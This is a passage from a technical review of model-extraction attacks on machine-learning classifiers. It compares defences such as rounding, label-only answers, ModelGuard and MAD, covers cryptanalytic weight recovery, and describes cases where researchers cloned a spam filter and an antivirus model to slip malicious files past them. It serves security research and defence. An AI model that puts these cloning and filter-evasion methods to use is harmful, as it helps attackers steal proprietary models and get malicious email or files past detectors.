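The last query is closer to the second stored answer, at a distance of 0.16, but the service still returns the first. If it always returned the nearest answer, an attacker could estimate the true scores by repeating queries. An attacker who sent the fourth image before the second answer was stored would receive (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and one who sent it again afterward would receive (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). The attacker could infer from the change that the true scores lie between the two. Their average, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), is only 0.04 from the true scores.

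Tang and colleagues measured this leak by sending 50,000 images twice to a version that chose the nearest answer. For the classifier of 256 kinds of object, the answer changed for 2,335 images, and averaging the two answers reduced the mean recovery error on those images from 0.300 to 0.193. These were under 5% of the images, too few to make a noticeable difference to the clone. The first-match rule removes the leak entirely because new answers only go to the end of a list, so the first match for a given image stays the same.

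A smaller leak remains, because a query that creates a new stored answer gets its true scores back exactly. An attacker who was the only user could recognise such an answer because it had never appeared before. But the lists soon almost stop growing. With a limit of 1.5, they held only hundreds of answers after 50,000 queries, so the attacker would learn the exact scores of very few images this way.

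The limit determines how coarse the answers are. At a limit of 0, the service returns exact scores. At 2, the largest distance possible, every query in a class matches the first stored answer, and the attacker learns nothing beyond the label. Between these extremes, clones became more accurate as the number of stored answers grew.

### Rounding and label-only answers

Rounding and label-only access also turn different score lists into the same output. Rounding to one decimal turns (0.12, 0.31, 0.26, 0.31) into (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). With ten classes, this still leaves more than 92,000 possible answers, because there are that many ways to divide a total of 1 into tenths among the classes. Label-only access leaves one possible answer per class.

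Tang and colleagues ran several attacks against each defence, including the partial Bayes attack, which used the true scores. The table shows the highest clone accuracy that any attack achieved against each defence. ModelGuard-S had a distortion limit of 1.0.

| Task | Target | No defence | Rounding | Labels only | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 85.67% | 83.00% | 81.76% | 75.81% | 75.17% |
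| 200 bird species | 82.19% | 71.28% | 66.33% | 53.33% | 55.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.11% | 65.96% | 64.83% | 61.19% | 59.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.70% | 87.86% | 87.37% | 86.16% | 85.36% |

Rounding lowered the attacker's results by about one point on three of the tasks and by 5 points on birds. The drop may be larger on birds because a classifier with 200 classes often spreads its probability thinly across them when given an unfamiliar photograph, and rounding turns every score below 0.05 into zero.

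The best attack on label-only answers was smoothing, in which the attacker submits three altered copies of each image. If the service labels two copies "cat" and one "dog", the attacker trains the clone on two thirds cat and one third dog, a rough score rebuilt from the labels. Smoothing raised clone accuracy by 3 to 6 points over training on one label per image, but it required three times as many queries.

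ModelGuard-S can't really protect better than label-only access, although it seems to on three of the four tasks. Its top labels are always correct, so an attacker can discard its scores and run the smoothing attack on the labels. That would give the same clones as label-only access: 75.81% on objects, 61.19% on CIFAR-100 and 86.16% on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues did not test this combination. ModelGuard-S does give customers approximate scores, with a distortion of at most 1.0, whereas label-only answers can be off by nearly 2.

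Clones also agreed less often with their targets, again mostly on birds. The highest agreement with the bird classifier fell from 79.67% without a defence to 59.27% under ModelGuard-S, compared with a drop from 89.72% to 87.14% on CIFAR-10.

### The floor under every such defence

As long as the top label is correct, no change to the scores can reduce the clone's accuracy below what an attacker can get by training it on the labels alone. *FlowGuard* (2026), which proposes a way of detecting attacks, makes this point about Reverse Sigmoid, MAD and ModelGuard.

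The height of this floor depends on the task. With one label for each of 50,000 photographs instead of the scores, the attacker lost 4 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-100, 11 on objects and 22 on birds. One reason for the difference is that the labels have to cover more classes in some tasks than in others. With ten classes, 50,000 queries yield an average of 5,000 labels per class, but with 200 classes they yield 250.

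A single label also leaves out more when there are many classes. If an attacker submits a photograph of a car to a classifier of 200 bird species, the top label is an almost arbitrary species, and the attacker loses the information in the other 199 scores.

The number of classes doesn't fully explain the loss, since the object classifier has more classes than the bird classifier and lost half as much. The attacker's photographs came from ImageNet, which contains many of the object classes but, as Orekondy and colleagues found, almost none of the bird species. When a photograph shows one of the target's classes, the label alone is good training data.

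An attacker who sees only labels can still copy the classifier more closely by making more queries, as Vorobeychik and Li's result about fixed classifiers predicts for attackers with realistic inputs and a suitable learning method. Thesia and Suthar compared clones trained on labels with clones trained on scores at three query budgets, using their attack, which searches for images with Stable Diffusion. The table gives the share of inputs on which clone and target agreed.

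| Target | 2,000 queries, labels / scores | 10,000 queries, labels / scores | 100,000 queries, labels / scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 52.1% / 65.4% | 81.5% / 88.1% | 92.4% / 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% / 58.3% | 68.9% / 79.4% | 83.1% / 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% / 28.4% | 45.0% / 53.6% | 59.4% / 65.1% |

In every row, 10,000 labels produced a better copy than 2,000 full lists of scores. The extra 8,000 queries would cost 8 to 16 dollars, at one or two dollars per 1,000.

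These figures are only a rough guide. The search is for images on which the target's scores are spread evenly over the classes, and it is unclear how an attacker without scores would find them. Some of the study's comparison figures are also surprisingly good. The older attack DFME reaches 87.8% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 queries and full scores, although it normally needs 20 million queries to produce a clone of about that accuracy.

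A service can get below the floor only by returning some wrong labels. EDM and Adaptive Misinformation do this mainly for unfamiliar inputs, so the floor remains for attackers who have realistic images.

### Getting more out of each label

Older attacks lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when they had no scores, according to tests in *Black-Box Dissector*. The attack of the same name recovers some of the missing information by covering parts of the images.

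In one example, a bird classifier's two highest scores on an ImageNet photograph were for Anna's hummingbird (0.136) and the common yellowthroat (0.117). Different parts of the picture produced the two scores. A label-only service returns "Anna's hummingbird", so the attacker learns nothing about the yellowthroat. But if the attacker covers the part that looks like a hummingbird and sends the picture again, the service may return "common yellowthroat".

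The attacker can't see which part of the picture the target relied on, so the attack uses the clone to estimate it. A standard method called Grad-CAM marks the regions that contributed most to the clone's label. The attacker makes several versions of the picture, each with a random rectangle covered, usually in one of those regions, and keeps the version that most reduces the clone's confidence in the original label. To save queries, the attacker sends the target only the altered pictures on which the clone is most confident, since these are the most likely to get a new label. If the target's label stays the same, the clone was probably relying on the wrong region, and training it on both pictures helps correct this.

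The second part of the attack requires no queries. The attacker takes pictures that the target has never labelled, covers random parts of them, and averages the clone's scores over several such versions of each picture. Training the next clone on these averages as well as on the target's labels makes it less likely to memorise individual pictures.

The table shows clone accuracy after 30,000 label-only queries.

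| Task | Target | KnockoffNets | *Black-Box Dissector* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.56% | 74.44% | 80.47% |
| House numbers | 96.45% | 84.50% | 91.57% |
| 256 kinds of object | 78.40% | 55.28% | 63.75% |
| 200 bird species | 77.10% | 28.03% | 44.43% |

For objects and birds, the attack also used an existing method to choose a varied set of photographs. That method alone gave 34.64% on birds, so covering parts of the images and reusing the clone's scores added about 10 points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 76.12% without the targeted covering and to 79.02% without the reused scores.

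The CIFAR-10 clone lost just over one percentage point of accuracy when the service used MAD, the defence that changes the direction of the clone's training step. More surprisingly, the attack also worked against Adaptive Misinformation, which returns wrong labels. At a setting so strict that the target's accuracy fell to 85.14%, the clone was still 74.40% accurate, compared with 54.98% for KnockoffNets. Without the reused scores, the clone's accuracy was 61.81%, so reusing them seems to have kept it from memorising the wrong labels.

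The clones were also more useful for attacking the original model. Adversarial examples built on a *Black-Box Dissector* clone fooled the CIFAR-10 target 76.63% of the time, compared with 57.85% for a KnockoffNets clone of the same design.

### Generated images that cover every class

An attacker without suitable photographs can use DFMS-HL, the label-only attack from *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, which uses an image generator. DFMS-HL needed 8 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, and its clone was 84.51% accurate. An earlier label-only method needed 4 billion queries, and its clone was only about 50% accurate.

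To spread the images over all the classes, the attack uses the clone's scores. Let $\alpha_j$ be the clone's average score for class $j$ over a batch of generated images. Besides making the images resemble its starting material, the generator's training tries to increase

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j\log\alpha_j .$$

This quantity is zero if the clone puts the whole batch in one class, and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, if the clone spreads the batch evenly across the $K$ classes. A varied batch is especially important to an attacker who sees only labels, because they learn very little about a class until the service returns its label.

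Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, measured how closely the variety of a classifier's answers correlates with the accuracy of its clone. They queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with different sets of images and calculated the spread of its answers over the ten classes (the maximum is 2.30). Their attackers could see the classifier's full scores.

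| Images sent to the target | Spread of the answers | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| House numbers | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| Images generated for variety | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Training on random noise produced a better clone than training on photographs of celebrities, so realism isn't what makes an image useful. The generated images didn't look much like the training data either, yet they worked about as well as CIFAR-100 pictures. Six sets of images are too few to show that variety alone causes the difference, but Liu and colleagues also built an attack that trained its generator only to produce varied images, and it did about as well as more complicated attacks.

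Photographs unrelated to the classifier's task can still be a useful starting point for a generator. When Sanyal and colleagues started their generator from pictures of house numbers, their CIFAR-10 clone reached 84.83% accuracy using only the labels the classifier returned. Starting from celebrity faces gave 85.82%. Liu and colleagues got 36.9% by sending house-number pictures directly to the classifier. The generator attack used many more queries, which explains part of the difference.

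Label-only copying is harder with 100 classes. Sanyal and colleagues used 10 million queries to copy a CIFAR-100 classifier that was 78.52% accurate. Their clone reached 72.83% accuracy when the generator started from CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 43.56% when it started from computer-drawn shapes. More queries might not have closed that gap. In their CIFAR-10 tests with drawn shapes, accuracy levelled off within 8 million queries, which suggests that the images were by then limiting the clone's accuracy.

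Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of queries needed. Wang and Luan describe a 2024 attack, DFHL-RS, that does this by generating images near the boundaries between classes and reusing them.

### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attackers need far fewer queries because they start from large public networks. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, gave the attacker 5,000 labels for random ImageNet photographs. The clone was a public vision network that already knew 14 million images, and the attacker trained only its last layer. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, generated the queries instead. A language model wrote descriptions of each class from its name, and an image generator turned them into pictures. These are among the strongest label-only results from the two studies:

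| Task | Attack | Queries | Target | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Raj and Varma | 5,000 | 97.61% | 94.53% |
| 256 kinds of object | Raj and Varma | 5,000 | 94.13% | 62.83% |
| 67 indoor scenes | Raj and Varma | 5,000 | 87.39% | 59.03% |
| 200 bird species | Wang, Teng and colleagues | 10,000 | 88.09% | 67.00% |

Returning only labels now offers almost no protection for the ten-class task. The 5,000 queries would cost 5 to 10 dollars, and the clone was more accurate than any that Tang and colleagues made with 50,000 queries and full scores.

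The tasks with more classes still show a wide gap between clone and target, partly because 5,000 queries provide only about 20 labels for each of 256 classes. When target and clone both used CLIP, a public network trained on images and their captions, accuracy rose to 68.30% on objects and 63.58% on indoor scenes. Raj and Varma also varied the budget from 2,000 to 20,000 queries on indoor scenes, and the extra queries helped the attacker most when the target was built on a large public network.

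Much of the CIFAR-10 result comes from the public network rather than the target. Raj and Varma found that the network already sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into well-separated groups before being trained on them, so the clone needed the target's labels for little more than naming the groups. In one test, the clone was more accurate than its target (82.97% against 80.74%) but agreed with it on only 73.20% of images. An attacker with such a network might do nearly as well by labelling a few hundred pictures by hand, and a defence would then protect little.

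The bird result is better evidence of copying, because training a model to tell 200 species apart takes expert labels. In 2021, *Black-Box Dissector* reached 58% of its target's accuracy on birds with 30,000 queries. The StolenLoRA clone reached 76% with a third as many. Some of the clone's accuracy may also have come from the generated pictures rather than the target, since the attacker knows which species each picture is supposed to show.

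The StolenLoRA attack depends heavily on the starting network. The target was a public network with a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter). With full scores, the clone of the bird classifier was 75.35% accurate when the attacker started from the same public network and 45.70% accurate when the attacker started from a different one. With a different starting network, labels sometimes worked better than scores. The clone of the object classifier reached 56.69% with labels and 51.75% with scores, perhaps because labels kept it from fitting the generated pictures too closely.

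Attackers may not need the class names. In *Stealix*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose an attack that refines its own image descriptions and needs neither the names nor a skilled prompt writer.

Medical images are a harder test, since doctors' labels are expensive and public networks have seen fewer medical images. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) studies attackers with 5,000 queries that return only labels. To get more labeled images without more queries, the attackers have two helper models label further images and keep only the confident labels.

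## Do rounding and noise protect the exact weights?

An attacker can train a working clone from labels alone, but recovering the target's exact weights takes much more precise measurements. Rounding the outputs stops the original weight-recovery attack, but an adapted version gets past mild rounding. By 2026 researchers had also recovered small trained networks using only labels, though these were far smaller than a typical image classifier.

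An exact copy here means a network that gives the same output as the target for every input, even if its units are ordered or scaled differently.

### How a change of slope reveals the weights

A ReLU network's output has a crease at the inputs where one unit switches on or off. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used these creases and ideas from code-breaking to recover networks with several hidden layers.

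The attacker first looks for a crease on a straight line between two inputs. If the whole line lies on one flat piece, the output at the midpoint is the average of the outputs at the two ends. If the output differs from that average, the line crosses a crease, and the attacker keeps halving the line to find it.

The attacker then measures the slope of the output on each side of the crease. Suppose the network takes two numbers as input. On one side, the slope is 1 for the first input and 4 for the second. On the other side, the slopes are 7 and 2. The other units contribute equally to both sides, so the change, (6, −2), comes entirely from the unit that switched, and its weights must be in the ratio 3 to −1.

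The unit's total is zero at the crease, so the attacker can solve for its constant $b$. If the crease passes through the input (1, 1), then $3-1+b=0$ and $b=-2$. The overall size of the weights doesn't matter, but their sign does, because it determines which side of the crease the unit is active on. The attacker needs a further test to find the sign.

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and repeat the procedure for the next layer. In general, the time the 2020 method needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a polynomial-time method for finding them.

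Carlini and colleagues took under an hour and about 3 million queries to recover a network with about 100,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits. The copy's output was within 0.00000003 of the target's on every input.

### Why the original attack needs precise outputs

The attacker has to measure slopes over very short distances to avoid crossing a second crease. The outputs therefore differ only slightly, and small errors in one layer grow in the next. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer could become $10^{-4}$ in the second and make the third unrecoverable. They developed a way to refine each layer before extracting the next, but still assumed that the target computes its answers with 64-bit precision.

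Noise disrupts such measurements too. If the attack has to detect a difference of $10^{-11}$ and the service adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each answer, the attacker has to average about $10^{16}$ repeated queries just to reduce the noise to the size of that difference.

Rounding protects simple models much less because the attacker doesn't need short steps. In the earlier logistic regression example, three exact scores gave weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. Rounding those scores to two decimals changes the results only to 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49. An attacker could reduce these errors by fitting the weights to more queries.

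### Rounding and longer steps

*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 MIT student project by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tests how much rounding it takes to stop weight recovery. The students rounded only the network's output and left its weights at full precision.

The original attack recovered eight of nine small networks from 64-bit outputs and none from outputs rounded to 32 bits or fewer. Rounding to 32 bits changed the output by only about one part in 10 billion, so it seemed to protect the weights without making the output less useful. Rounding the network's weights to 16 bits instead barely affected the attack, because it could still measure smooth slopes in the output.

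The students then adapted the attack to take longer steps. Suppose the output has a slope of 0.5 and the service rounds to the nearest 0.01. Two inputs 0.00002 apart will usually return the same answer, so the slope appears to be zero. Two inputs 2 apart have true outputs that differ by 1. Rounding can change that difference by at most 0.01, so the estimated slope lies between 0.495 and 0.505.

The adapted attack lengthens each step until the output has changed by many rounding units, then checks the output at the midpoint to confirm that the step hasn't crossed a crease. It fails when the rounding is so coarse that a long enough step would always cross one.

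Noman and colleagues ran it on networks with one hidden layer, training three at each of two sizes. They counted a copy as useful if its average error was less than half the average size of the target's output, which is a loose standard.

| Precision | Output rounded to nearest | Useful copies, 10 hidden units | Useful copies, 20 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.0000000005 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
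| 20 bits | 0.000002 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 bits | 0.000008 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 bits | 0.00003 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 bits | 0.008 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

These copies were much less exact than those of the original attack. For a network with 40 hidden units and about 3,300 weights, the error was 12% after 7.7 million queries at 32 bits, and 35% after 12.2 million queries at 18 bits. Carlini and colleagues had recovered a slightly larger network almost perfectly from unrounded outputs, using about 370,000 queries.

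Rounding to 8 bits, which changes the output by about 0.1%, does not reliably protect the weights, although the students conclude that it is safe. In their own test on a single network with two hidden layers, the adapted attack had an error of only 11% at 8 bits and failed only at 4 bits.

Longer steps should also help against noise. With noise of 0.001 and two inputs that are 2 apart, the error in the slope is about 0.0007, even without repeated queries. Noman and colleagues did not test this.

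### Recovering weights from labels

Returning only the label is the most extreme form of rounding, and researchers long regarded it as a defence against exact recovery. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) described the first attack to achieve it from labels alone. Extracting a network with 100,000 weights took several hours on one processor core, but the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially.

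These attacks work because the boundary between two labels is also made of flat pieces, and it bends where it meets a crease. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different labels. Each halving takes one query, so 40 queries reduce the uncertainty by a factor of about a trillion. Rounding the output doesn't reduce this precision, because it comes from the attacker's choice of inputs.

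The attacker then follows the boundary until it bends and measures its direction on both sides. If the bend occurs where a first-layer unit switches on or off, the two directions differ by a multiple of that unit's weights. The attacker can't tell from labels how much each direction contributes, so one bend only narrows the weights down to a plane. A second bend from the same unit gives another plane, and the two planes normally meet in a line, which gives the ratios between the weights.

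In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others published a label-only attack whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. In their experiments on trained networks, though, they found the signs by using access to the network's internals that a real attacker would not have. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) showed that units that are always active can make the attack infeasible, because a unit that never switches leaves no crease to find.

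Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) were the first to recover trained deep networks from labels without any inside access (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). The earlier method found each unit's sign by walking along the boundary, starting from 100 to 1,000 different bends. Theirs reuses about 50 bends that the attacker has already collected. The boundary's direction contains a component along the unit's weights only on the side of a bend where the unit is active, so comparing the two sides over many bends identifies the active side.

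In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a faster way to work out which bends belong to the same unit. For one layer of 64 units, it took about four hours, while they estimated that the 2025 method would take about two months. They also attacked LeNet-5, a small convolutional network that applies the same filters at every position in an image, so bends from different positions give information about the same weights.

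| Study | Target | Part recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | 4 hidden layers of 64 units | Two layers and 26 units of a third, without signs | up to 4.9 billion per layer |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | LeNet-5 | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | 4 hidden layers of 16 units | All but rarely active units | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | 6 hidden layers of 16 units | All but rarely active units | 106 billion |

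The networks that Ito and colleagues recovered have only about 14,000 weights. The copies gave the same label as the targets on 98.5% to 100% of random noise inputs. At one dollar per 1,000 queries, copying a smaller network would cost $5.3 million and copying a larger one $106 million. At 1,000 queries per second, it would take two months for a smaller network and more than three years for a larger one. But an attacker who only wants a working clone of a digit classifier can get one with thousands of labels.

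These attacks usually assume that the attacker knows the network's design. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for convolutional networks. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so most of its recovered weights are zero. The pattern of zeros reveals the size and spacing of the filters, even if the attacker sees only labels instead of full outputs.

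Adding fresh noise to each query's output could be a better defence than rounding, if the service adds it before choosing the label. Rounding leaves a sharp boundary that an attacker can locate by binary search, but noise makes nearby labels random. If the noise blurs the boundary over a width of 0.001, locating one point to within a billionth takes roughly $(0.001/10^{-9})^2$, or a trillion, queries instead of a few dozen. The label-only studies did not test this defence. As with the randomised SVM, an attacker could still train an ordinary clone.

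### Training the network to resist

A defender can also try to make the weights harder to separate. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, present TraintoDefend as the first defence against this type of attack, although *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) proposed one earlier. TraintoDefend adds a penalty during training for differences between the weights of units in the same layer. This is meant to make the units switch on and off together, so that an attacker can measure only their combined effect.

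The penalty changed accuracy by less than one percentage point and required no extra computation when the network answered queries. The existing attack took between 14 minutes and 4 hours on undefended networks, but did not succeed on defended ones within the 48-hour limit. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that the defence does not improve theoretical security.

Their explanation is flawed because the attacker doesn't need to separate units with identical weights and constants. Suppose two such units have weights (3, −1) and outgoing weights 2 and 5. When they switch together, the slope changes by (21, −7), which still gives the correct ratio of 3 to −1. The attacker can replace the pair with one unit whose outgoing weight is 7 without changing the output.

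In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the similar units rarely switched together anyway. In about 1.6 million measurements on six defended networks, no step of about 0.00003 or less crossed the creases of two first-layer units.

The attack was failing at a later stage, when it grouped measurements by unit. With 784 inputs, it matched two measurements if as few as ten of their weight ratios agreed. Measurements from similar units passed this test easily, and each false match joined two groups, until the attack had merged all the units into one.

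Wu and colleagues replaced the test with one that compares all the available weights at once and checks the constants. This raised recovery of the first layer from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with errors of at most 0.00002%. They tested only the first layer and did not recover the signs. However, Kurian and Aysu had argued that protecting the first layer was enough to protect the whole network, so recovering it removes the basis for the defence.

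Wu and colleagues also conclude from the longer-step and label-only attacks that restricting output precision does not generally prevent weight recovery.

### Which classifiers are small enough?

None of these experiments attacked a commercial service. The most exposed classifiers are linear models such as logistic regression, followed by small, fully connected ReLU networks that accept arbitrary numbers as input. A fraud or credit model that takes a few dozen measurements as input could be one of these. The 2020 attack handled 100,000 weights using full-precision outputs, while the largest network that Ito and colleagues fully recovered from labels alone had about 14,000.

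Common image classifiers are well beyond this range. A ResNet-18, one of the smaller standard designs, has about 11 million weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that these attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, and do not apply to the paper's larger 16-bit convolutional networks.

The input format can also be an obstacle. The label-only attacks assume the attacker can send any list of numbers, but an ordinary image file allows only 256 levels per colour. An attacker limited to such files could not keep halving the distance to a boundary.

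A small network inside a device or a sealed program is easier to attack than one behind a paid service. The owner may have hidden the weights, but anyone who can run the network can query it billions of times for little more than the cost of electricity. Carlini and colleagues include such models among the possible targets.

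## What do the defences cost, and what do real services do?

Every defence that makes a classifier harder to copy has a drawback. Customers may get less informative scores or more wrong answers, and the operator may have to train extra models or use more computing time on each query. Official security advice favours simpler steps, such as limiting queries and withholding scores that customers don't need. In 2019, researchers copied a commercial spam filter using the scores it wrote into email headers.

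### Scores that tell customers less

Many customers use the scores to decide when to trust an answer. Someone using an animal classifier might discard any picture with a low top score because it may not show an animal. Tang and colleagues tested how well this check works under ModelGuard-S, which returns the same output for a group of similar score lists.

They measured it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs that the check accepts against the share of unfamiliar inputs that it wrongly accepts, at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a random familiar input has a higher top score than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

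Suppose three familiar pictures have top scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.70 and 0.40. The familiar picture has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the service returned 0.80 for the pictures with 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70, two of those five pairs would become ties and the AUROC would fall to 0.67. If it returned only labels, all six pairs would be ties and the AUROC would be 0.5.

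For unfamiliar inputs, Tang and colleagues used pictures of textures with the object and bird classifiers, and traffic signs with the two CIFAR classifiers. Under ModelGuard-S, the AUROC was at least 0.8 at L1 distortion limits up to 0.75. In most cases it stayed above 0.7, which they consider acceptable, up to a limit of 1.5. ModelGuard-S can't protect a classifier better than label-only access does, so these usable scores are the main reason to choose it. But its clone accuracies in the earlier comparisons were measured at a limit of 1.0. A service that needs an AUROC of 0.8 might have to set a lower limit, which would make the clones somewhat more accurate.

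ModelGuard-W, which moves probability from the most likely class to the least likely one, distorts the scores more. At a limit of 1.0 it can move half of the total probability, so even a completely certain answer comes back with a top score of about 0.5. If a hospital asked a doctor to check every scan scoring below 0.9, the doctor would have to check them all. The operator could tell customers how to convert the scores back, but an attacker could follow the same instructions.

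### Errors, delays and extra models

Adaptive Misinformation gives deliberately wrong answers when the target is unsure, and some of those answers go to customers. Tang and colleagues chose its thresholds to avoid a large loss of accuracy. In their experiments, the defence lowered the target's accuracy from 85.67% to 84.16% on 256 kinds of object, and from 93.70% to 92.42% on CIFAR-10. The share of wrong answers on CIFAR-10 therefore rose by a fifth, from 6.30% to 7.58%, which is 12,800 more mistakes per million queries.

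The table compares the costs of the defences on the object classifier.

| Defence | Target accuracy | Largest L1 distortion | Substantial delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.67% | 0 | No |
| Labels only | 85.67% | 1.99 | No |
| Rounding to one decimal | 85.67% | 1.00 | No |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 85.67% | 1.01 | No |
| MAD | 85.67% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 84.16% | 2.00 | No |
| ModelGuard-W | 85.67% | 1.00 | Yes |
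| ModelGuard-S | 85.67% | 1.00 | No |

MAD is slow because it works out a training direction for every class, and ModelGuard-W is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every query. Tang and colleagues plotted the response times on scales that run to 400 milliseconds for the object and bird classifiers and to about half that for the CIFAR ones, so the slowest defence probably takes a few tenths of a second. Someone uploading one photograph would hardly notice that delay, but 50,000 photographs processed one after another at 0.4 seconds each would take more than five and a half hours. ModelGuard-S adds very little time because it only compares each new answer with a stored list, which takes up little memory.

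Most of the burden of an ensemble falls on the operator. EDM, the ensemble whose models disagree on unfamiliar images, has five models, so it needs about five times as much computation to train and five times as much storage as a single model. The operator has to repeat that training whenever the classifier is updated. Answering a query takes little extra computation, because only one of the five models runs. According to Kariyappa and colleagues, the small network that selects the model adds about 2.5% to the computation for a CIFAR-10 query.

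They also point out that a data centre can avoid the extra storage if it already runs copies of the classifier on several machines. It can put a different model on each machine and send each query to the right one. A phone or a camera would have to store all five models. MISLEADER, which averages the answers of three networks, must run all three for every query, so the extra computation grows with the number of customers.

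### When does a fivefold rise in queries matter?

Some attacks on defended services need several queries per image. The averaging attack on EDM, for example, needs five. Whether this deters an attacker depends on their alternatives, and the obvious one is to get the labels elsewhere.

Suppose the attacker needs labels for $n$ images. The service charges $p$ per query, the defence forces the attacker to send $m$ queries per image, and a label from another source costs $c$. Copying costs $mnp$ and labelling costs $nc$, so the defence changes which is cheaper only if

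$$p < c < mp .$$

Copying a classifier with 50,000 images at $1.50 per 1,000 queries costs $75 without the defence and $375 with it. That query price is in the middle of the range that image services charged when Orekondy and colleagues wrote. The label prices in the table are assumptions.

| Cost of one label | Cost of 50,000 labels | Cheaper without the defence | Cheaper with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
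| 0.1 cents | $50 | Labelling | Labelling |
| 0.5 cents | $250 | Copying | Labelling |
| 5 cents | $2,500 | Copying | Copying |
| $2 | $100,000 | Copying | Copying |

The defence makes a difference only if a label costs between 0.15 and 0.75 cents. At 0.75 cents a label, a person who labels one picture every five seconds, or 720 an hour, would earn $5.40 an hour. Few people work for that little, though software that labels pictures automatically might cost that little per label. When a doctor has to label scans, copying the classifier is still far cheaper than paying for the labels, even with the defence.

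The fivefold increase matters more when queries are expensive. At two cents per query, the defence would raise the cost of copying from $1,000 to $5,000, and an attacker who could buy labels for five cents each would do that instead. The defence could also make an attacker give up, but at the lower price this would happen only if the clone was worth between $75 and $375 to them. An operator could get the same effect by charging five times as much, but then every customer would pay the higher price.

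This calculation assumes that both methods need the same number of images and produce equally good models. Labels from people may be more accurate than the target's, in which case the attacker would need fewer of them. But the attacker can copy a bird classifier with almost any photographs, while labelling by hand requires photographs of the right birds.

### The spam filter that published its scores

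Proofpoint's email filter for companies scored each incoming message and recorded the details in the header, the block of technical information that travels with an email. Researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security noticed this in 2019. According to *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, the researchers sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a copy. They then studied the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that would get good scores.

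NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US standards agency's database of software flaws, lists this as a vulnerability. The researchers could read the score without breaking into anything, because the company's mail server may return an email sent to a nonexistent address with the score in its new header.

Proofpoint rated the problem low in severity, at 3.7 out of 10, in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). It said the copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam. It also said that most customers ran a second, newer spam detector alongside the copied one, and that Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. MITRE, however, reports that the researchers' emails got past the live system.

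Proofpoint argued that nobody could copy the newer detector in the same way, because it updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Its response included no test results. The argument is plausible for an attacker who gathers scores from many mailboxes, because those scores would come from many different models. It is weaker for an attacker who gathers scores from a single mailbox and uses the copy before the model has changed much.

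The main remedy was a setting that rejects email to nonexistent addresses before the mail server can return it. Customers could also stop the product from adding the header. Hiding the scores this way had almost no downside. Proofpoint said that the filter would work just as well without the header, which mostly helped customers see the scores in their other systems.

However, it would not have prevented all copying. An attacker with a mailbox behind the filter can still see which emails arrive, and each one gives them a label. Another case in MITRE's catalogue shows that labels can be enough. Researchers ran malicious and harmless files through Kaspersky's antivirus software, labelled each file with the software's verdict and trained their own model on the results. They altered malicious files until their model accepted them, and most of the altered files then got past the real detector.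 The researchers also had part of the software running on their own computer, so they could work out which features of a file it examined.

In both cases the attackers were researchers testing a product, and they wanted to get past a filter. We can't tell from either case how often someone copies a classifier to avoid paying for it, and anyone who did would have no reason to publish the result.

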